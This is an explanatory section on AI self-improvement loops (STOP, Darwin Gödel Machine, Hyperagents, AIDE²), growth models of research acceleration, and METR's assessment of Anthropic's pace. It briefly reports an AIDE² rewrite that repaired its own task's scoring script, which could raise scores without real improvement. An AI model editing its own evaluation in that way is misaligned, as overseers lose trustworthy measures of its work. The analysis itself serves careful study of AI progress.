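A loop can improve its candidates and its generator while the procedure that improves them stays the same. For example, Khatri and colleagues found that runs levelled off under a given training recipe, and they raised the ceiling themselves by changing the recipe between runs. If a loop could find such changes on its own, each better procedure might help it find the next one sooner. Such a loop is more likely to accelerate than one with a fixed procedure.

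In this section, an *improver* is a program that rewrites other programs to raise their scores. The direct test for acceleration gives an improved improver and its predecessor the same starting program and budget, then compares their results. The four systems below keep their language models frozen and change the *harness*, the code that writes a model's prompts, manages its memory and decides what to try next.

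### STOP and the Darwin Gödel Machine

In 2023, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues described STOP, the Self-Taught Optimizer. It starts with a short program, the improver, that prompts a language model for better versions of other programs and keeps the one with the highest score. They then ran the improver on its own code. With GPT-4, the rewritten improver beat the original on tasks not used in the rewriting. With the weaker GPT-3.5, repeated rewriting made the improver worse on average. Both versions had the same cap on model calls but could make different numbers of calls within it, so part of the GPT-4 gain may have come from making more calls.

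The Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change is worthwhile. The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) uses tests instead of proofs. A coding agent edits its own code, a benchmark scores the new version, and an archive keeps the versions so that later edits can start from any of them. On Polyglot, a set of programming tasks, its score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agent that solves the tasks also makes the next edits, so getting better at programming should also make it better at improving itself. The original experiments supported this, since the system did worse when its first agent had to make every edit.

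The skill of making improvements didn't carry over to other work. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) customised the Darwin Gödel Machine by hand for two new tasks, predicting which research papers a conference would accept and designing rewards for training a robot. They then used the resulting agents as improvers on a third task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. After 50 iterations, the median improvement was zero, the same as for the system's initial agent.

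### Hyperagents

The Darwin Gödel Machine always uses the same hand-written procedure to decide what an agent should change about itself. Zhang and colleagues removed this restriction by combining the part that does the task and the part that makes the edits into one program, a *hyperagent*, that can rewrite all of itself. The rules for scoring versions and choosing which to extend stayed fixed in the main experiments.

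They ran it for 100 iterations on the paper and robot tasks together. These are median test scores over five runs:

| Version | Predicting acceptance | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Best agent, improver fixed | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Best agent, improver editable | 0.710 | 0.372 |

Editing the improver clearly helped when the number of iterations was equal. But the starting agent scored zero on the papers because it gave its answers in the wrong format, so much of the first column may depend on whether an improver fixed that one error. The error also had a larger effect because the system skipped the full evaluation on both tasks if an agent failed a short trial on either.

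The next experiment came close to the direct test. Zhang and colleagues took one hyperagent from each of the five runs and moved it to mathematics grading, where they kept its improver fixed for 50 iterations. To find out which part of the program mattered, they also moved the two parts separately:

| Carried over from the earlier runs | Median improvement | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0 | 0.0 to 0.130 |
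| Task-solving part | 0.100 | 0.0 to 0.560 |
| Improver | 0.620 | 0.550 to 0.660 |
| Both | 0.630 | 0.540 to 0.630 |

The improved improver was far better than its predecessor on a task neither had seen. Its additions included a log of which changes raised scores and a memory of what had gone wrong. One stored note recorded that a recent edit had made the agent accept almost every paper, and proposed a correction.

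That is good evidence that a system can become better at improving, but not that its progress accelerates. The starting agent again scored zero because of its answer format, so the test mainly compares how well the improvers get a broken program working. The budget also limited only the number of iterations, so it didn't account for improvers that used more model calls in each one.

A longer run suggests that the benefit was mostly a head start. When both versions could keep rewriting their improvers for 200 iterations, the one with earlier experience reached 0.640 and the fresh one reached 0.610, a difference that was not statistically significant. The fresh version had evidently learned most of what it needed during the run.

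Gains were also much smaller when the starting program already worked. An experienced improver that started with a published grading program raised accuracy on the full benchmark from 56.1% to 60.1% in 200 iterations. Zhang and colleagues write that their results don't yet establish self-accelerating improvement. The checkpoint test proposed earlier for retrained generators would also work for improvers if each one started from the same working program with the same amount of money.

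### AIDE²: seven improvements from one improver

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system built at the company Weco AI that found seven successive improvements in eight days without human help. In its inner loop, a research agent works on tasks such as training a model or speeding up an algorithm. In its outer loop, a second agent rewrites the first one's code, and the system keeps the new version if it scores higher on hidden tests. Every version gets the same dollar budget for each task, covering model calls and running the code. This controls cost more strictly than any of the other three systems does.

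The system accepted seven of the run's 99 rewrites, at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85, and the score on the hidden tests rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Two further runs accepted two and four rewrites. With the accepted rewrites, the agent switched between broad strategies when it got stuck and read a short summary of its earlier attempts instead of the full history. By the end of a typical run, the summary made its prompts 7 to 50 times shorter, so the same money could pay for more attempts.

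However, an agent that Weco's staff had built made all 99 proposals, and the improved agents never replaced it. In this run, "recursive" means that each accepted version became the starting point for the next rewrite, as in any search with an archive. Because the improver stayed fixed, the seven improvements can't show that improvers get better, and the steps at which they occurred show no sign that progress sped up.

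The held-out benchmarks are more informative than the score that the search was trying to raise. One accepted rewrite, for instance, repaired a faulty scoring script for one of the search's own tasks, which could raise the score without making the agent a better researcher. Srikanth and colleagues tested three versions and the human-built agent on four benchmarks that had no influence on the run (higher is better):

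| Benchmark | Start | After step 47 | After step 85 | Human-built agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench, programming contests | 1,536 | 1,713 | 1,790 | 1,511 |
| MLE-Bench, machine-learning contests | 0.678 | 0.730 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| FML-Bench, research code (%) | 15.0 | 19.7 | 19.9 | 19.6 |
| WeatherBench 2, forecasting | 0.262 | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.404 |

The gains are real, but they follow the usual pattern of a search that slows down. On three of the benchmarks, almost all of the gains came by step 47. Only the programming contests show a clear gain after that, and it is less than half the size of the earlier one.

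Srikanth and colleagues tested this directly in what they call the *ignition test*. They used the step-47 agent to run the outer loop and compared it with the human-built agent that had discovered it. Both started by rewriting the same step-47 agent, and each made three runs of 50 steps. Final scores averaged 0.780 for the step-47 agent and 0.782 for the human-built one.

The discovered agent's average reached its final level after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the other agent. If both were approaching the same ceiling, speed would be a better measure than the final score, and getting there twice as fast would be a large advantage. But each agent had only three runs, so the researchers call the result inconclusive, and they say that doing enough runs to settle it would be prohibitively expensive. Chance affects both the inner searches and which rewrites the outer loop accepts,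 so a single mistaken acceptance can send the rest of a run in the wrong direction.

The effect of changing only the harness also varies by model. On the programming contests, the cheap model Gemini 3 Flash, at $20 a run with the final harness, beat Anthropic's much stronger Claude Fable 5 with the original harness (1,858 to 1,796). On MLE-Bench, Fable 5 gained almost nothing from the new harness.

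### What the surveys conclude

In their September 2026 survey, Wen and colleagues compare studies of self-improvement by whether they include independent tests, control the resources used, check transfer to other tasks and measure more than one round. They conclude that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing later ones, but that nobody has shown that improvement reliably accelerates. They say the main constraints are the quality of feedback, updates that interfere with one another and the need for independent validation.

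The four systems here fit the verdict of "not established". Hyperagents got better at producing improvements in a limited setting. The AIDE² test was too small to give an answer and could easily have missed a modest speed-up, so the verdict doesn't rule one out. The experiments also don't cover the most ambitious kind of loop, in which a system can change the standard it is improved against. Very little of the work in the July 2026 survey of 1,250 papers allows this, and nearly all of it improves systems against a fixed outside standard.

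### A growth model and its threshold

Forecasters who want to know whether AI research as a whole could accelerate usually start with a model from the economics of growth. Let $A$ be algorithmic quality, the amount of useful work that AI can do with a given amount of computing. Let $S$ be research input, the amount of effective research work being done. Then

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = k\,S^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}.$$

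The left side is the growth rate of $A$, and $k$ is a constant. The exponent $\lambda$ measures how much extra research helps, and is usually below one because doubling the number of researchers leads to some duplicated work. The exponent $\beta$ measures how quickly further gains become harder as $A$ rises.

Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed set of computers. If $A$ doubles, the same computers do twice as much research, so $S$ is proportional to $A$. Substituting this gives

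$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{\lambda-\beta}.$$

Each doubling of $A$ therefore multiplies the growth rate by $2^{\lambda-\beta}$. The extra research raises it by a factor of $2^\lambda$, and the extra difficulty lowers it by a factor of $2^\beta$. Growth speeds up if $\lambda > \beta$, or equivalently if

$$r = \frac{\lambda}{\beta} > 1.$$

This is the same condition as in the toy model at the start, with $1+a = 2^\lambda$ and $1-d = 2^{-\beta}$ for each doubling.

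The table shows one case on each side of the threshold, and a third in which the number of researchers stays constant and AI does no research. In all three, $\beta$ is 0.5 and the first doubling takes six months.

| Months needed for | Constant research input | $\lambda = 0.25$, $r = 0.5$ | $\lambda = 0.75$, $r = 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st doubling | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 2nd doubling | 8.5 | 7.1 | 5.0 |
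| 5th doubling | 24 | 12 | 3.0 |
| 10th doubling | 136 | 29 | 1.3 |
| All ten | 449 | 148 | 31 |

With $r = 1.5$, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many would fit into 38 months. No real quantity can grow that way, so something the model leaves out would have to slow the growth first. With $r = 0.5$, each doubling takes longer than the last, but a thousandfold improvement still takes about 12 years instead of 37. In that case the gains compound without accelerating, and they would still transform the field.

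The threshold is harder to reach if AI does only part of the research. When doubling $A$ multiplies $S$ by only $2^f$, with $f$ below one, growth speeds up only if $f\lambda > \beta$. With $\lambda = 0.75$ and $\beta = 0.5$, $f$ would have to exceed two thirds.

Published estimates of $r$ fall on both sides of one. Besiroglu, Erdil and Ho (2024), in *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, estimated it from the history of several kinds of software. They found a value of about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish, which has unusually detailed records, and values above one for some other fields. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, used a central value of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6, which is too wide to settle whether $r$ is above or below one. The estimates also come from periods when people did the research,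 and $r$ may change as the easiest improvements run out.

### Fixed compute and slow experiments

Researchers need computers to test their ideas, so a company can't always double its progress by doubling its research labour. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the forecaster Ryan Greenblatt:

$$\text{software progress} \propto (\text{labour})^{0.55} \times (\text{R\&D compute})^{0.45}.$$

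Doubling both inputs doubles progress. Doubling labour alone raises it by 46%, and doubling progress with fixed compute takes about 3.5 times the labour.

In the growth model, 0.55 replaces $\lambda$ when compute is fixed and AI supplies the labour, so growth speeds up only if $\beta$ is below 0.55. If compute for experiments grows as fast as AI labour, $\beta$ only has to be below 1. With $\beta = 0.7$, each doubling of $A$ would slow growth by 10% in the first case and speed it up by 23% in the second. A company's growth could therefore go from speeding up to slowing down just because it ran short of chips.

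Even Greenblatt's formula lets labour make up for scarce compute without limit. Some experiments simply take time, however, such as a training run that has to finish before anyone knows whether an idea works. Suppose such waiting takes up 20% of the research process and AI speeds up everything else in proportion to $A$. As with slow evaluation in a search loop, research can then never go more than five times as fast. With $\beta = 0.3$, the growth rates relative to the start are:

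| Algorithmic quality | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without waiting | 1.00 | 1.62 | 2.64 | 4.29 | 6.96 | 18.4 | 48.5 |
| With 20% waiting | 1.00 | 1.35 | 1.65 | 1.79 | 1.74 | 1.35 | 0.93 |

With waiting, growth speeds up for about three doublings, levels off and then slows, because difficulty keeps rising after research has almost reached its top speed. Someone who measured only the first two doublings would find real acceleration but could badly overestimate how long it would last. The 20% is an assumption, and AI could reduce the waiting, for example by learning more from smaller experiments.

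Data from companies haven't settled how well labour can replace compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated this from figures for four AI companies. They found that labour and compute could easily replace each other in one version of their analysis, but hardly at all in another that allowed for the growing size of frontier experiments.

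### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best public evidence about a whole company comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies it assesses, though they give it free access to their models. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing employees and studying internal data.

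METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the details:

| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate, from Anthropic's own capability index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
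| Range across other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Estimate that includes other developers' models | 1.4 times |
| Figures that would not surprise METR | Nearer 1.3 or 3 times |

The main estimate means that the past year brought roughly two years of progress at the earlier rate. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Either the earlier scores of Anthropic's models were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or the company's models are less specialised for benchmarks than its competitors' models. METR also guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain.

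Outsiders can't check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR says that much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in several ways, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to combine it. Publishing everything would have let other researchers test the 80% figure, though it might not have produced agreement.

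Anthropic's own estimates were close to METR's. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company said in August that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of the company's report gave a central estimate of just under two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators.

The number matters partly because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at two. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the company will count progress as dramatically accelerated when capabilities improve twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, provided that AI's research work is a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section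 in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### One doubling is not yet a trend

Cotra points out that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Suppose, for example, that every two years' worth of progress, measured at the old pace, doubles the pace. The latest two years' worth took one year. The next would take six months, the one after that three, and all the remaining steps, even infinitely many, would fit into the same one-year period that began with the six-month step.

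The weak step is assuming that the pace will double again. METR compared two periods, which gives one ratio, and it would take at least a third period to find out whether that ratio repeats. EvoTune's two stretches were likewise too few to establish that its advantage was growing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, lists among the assessment's central conclusions that there were no observed bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. This is evidence against an immediate slowdown, but weaker evidence about later years, because in the example with 20% waiting the growth rate also rises steadily through the first few doublings.

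METR's figure also measures progress per year, while a search experiment should measure progress per unit of cost. If a company doubles its pace while tripling its research spending, each dollar buys less progress than before. Whether progress has "doubled" depends on the index too, because spacing the scores differently could make the same models appear to have improved more or less.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

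If METR's central figures are right, AI supplied 80% of a 90% increase in the pace of progress, so it made progress about 72% faster. Tadepalli argues that AI's share is smaller. If AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to buy more computing for their experiments, and part of the speed-up then comes from the extra computing. Accounting for this lowers AI's share to below 50%. If the share was 50% and the pace was the lower figure of 1.4 times, AI made progress only about 20% faster.

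Part of this disagreement is about how to assign credit. If a company bought computers because AI had given its researchers more ideas worth testing, AI indirectly contributed to the gains from those computers. The distinction matters for forecasts mainly because research labour and computing can grow at different rates. Better AI can add research labour as soon as a company deploys it, while adding computing takes chips, power and money.

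Measures of capability alone can't settle the question, because they don't show what made the models better. For example, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports the trend in *pretraining loss* at Anthropic, where Kaplan is chief science officer. Pretraining loss measures how well a model compresses text before any reinforcement learning, and it can fall because of better algorithms, more computing or both. The amount of computing used to train a finished model isn't a reliable guide either, because a company can train that model with little computing after using far more on experiments to find out how.

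Google DeepMind describes a feedback loop more directly in its statements about Gemini, but the measured effect is small. AlphaEvolve, which uses Gemini to write code, cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Halving it would take about 69 gains of that size. We can't tell from this figure whether the next Gemini found further savings any sooner.

The share of work that AI does is easier to publish than AI's effect on speed, but it isn't a substitute. The July survey notes that Claude reportedly wrote more than 80% of Anthropic's merged code by May 2026, while choosing which research problems to pursue remained a bottleneck. A company whose AI writes all its code may still spend most of its time waiting for experiments or deciding what to test. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes reporting how the company divides its compute as well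 as how much research AI performs. Publishing both regularly would help distinguish Tadepalli's explanation from METR's.

### From search loops to companies, and back

A company's progress doesn't necessarily level off when one of its search loops does. The loop has one set of tasks, one evaluator and usually one model, whereas a company can drop a method that has stopped producing gains and move its people and computers to another. If AI helps the company find new methods faster, its progress could accelerate even if each search slows down. The July survey makes a related distinction, describing automated research as compounding across systems rather than within one.

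Small experiments can also miss effects that would matter over several years. With three runs of each improver, it would be very hard to detect that one is 10% better than its predecessor, but ten such gains in a row would make the last improver 2.6 times as productive as the original.

Success in a loop doesn't automatically carry over to a company's research. Hyperagents could test each new grading program against answers from human experts, and AIDE² worked on tasks with a numerical score. Much of a company's research has no such quick test. An agent that excels at raising a given score may be no better than its predecessor at deciding which score is worth raising. The longest and most expensive experiments also allow few attempts.

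Evidence about a company is just as weak a guide to whether retraining a candidate generator compounds its gains. Anthropic could double its pace because its models write code, find bugs and run experiments for its staff, even if none of its searches ever retrained the model doing the searching. There is also no comparison version of Anthropic that had the same staff and computers over the past year but only the previous year's models.

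A company could make part of that comparison internally. It could randomly assign similar research projects to teams using either its newest model or the previous one, give the teams equal staff and compute, and have judges score the results without knowing which model each team used. This would estimate how much the newer model adds to research at equal cost. Repeating the experiment with each new model would show whether that contribution was growing, and comparing the cost of similar-sized advances over time would show how fast the work was getting harder. Short projects would miss gains that take years to appear, such as those from a new kind of model that works better only at large scale.
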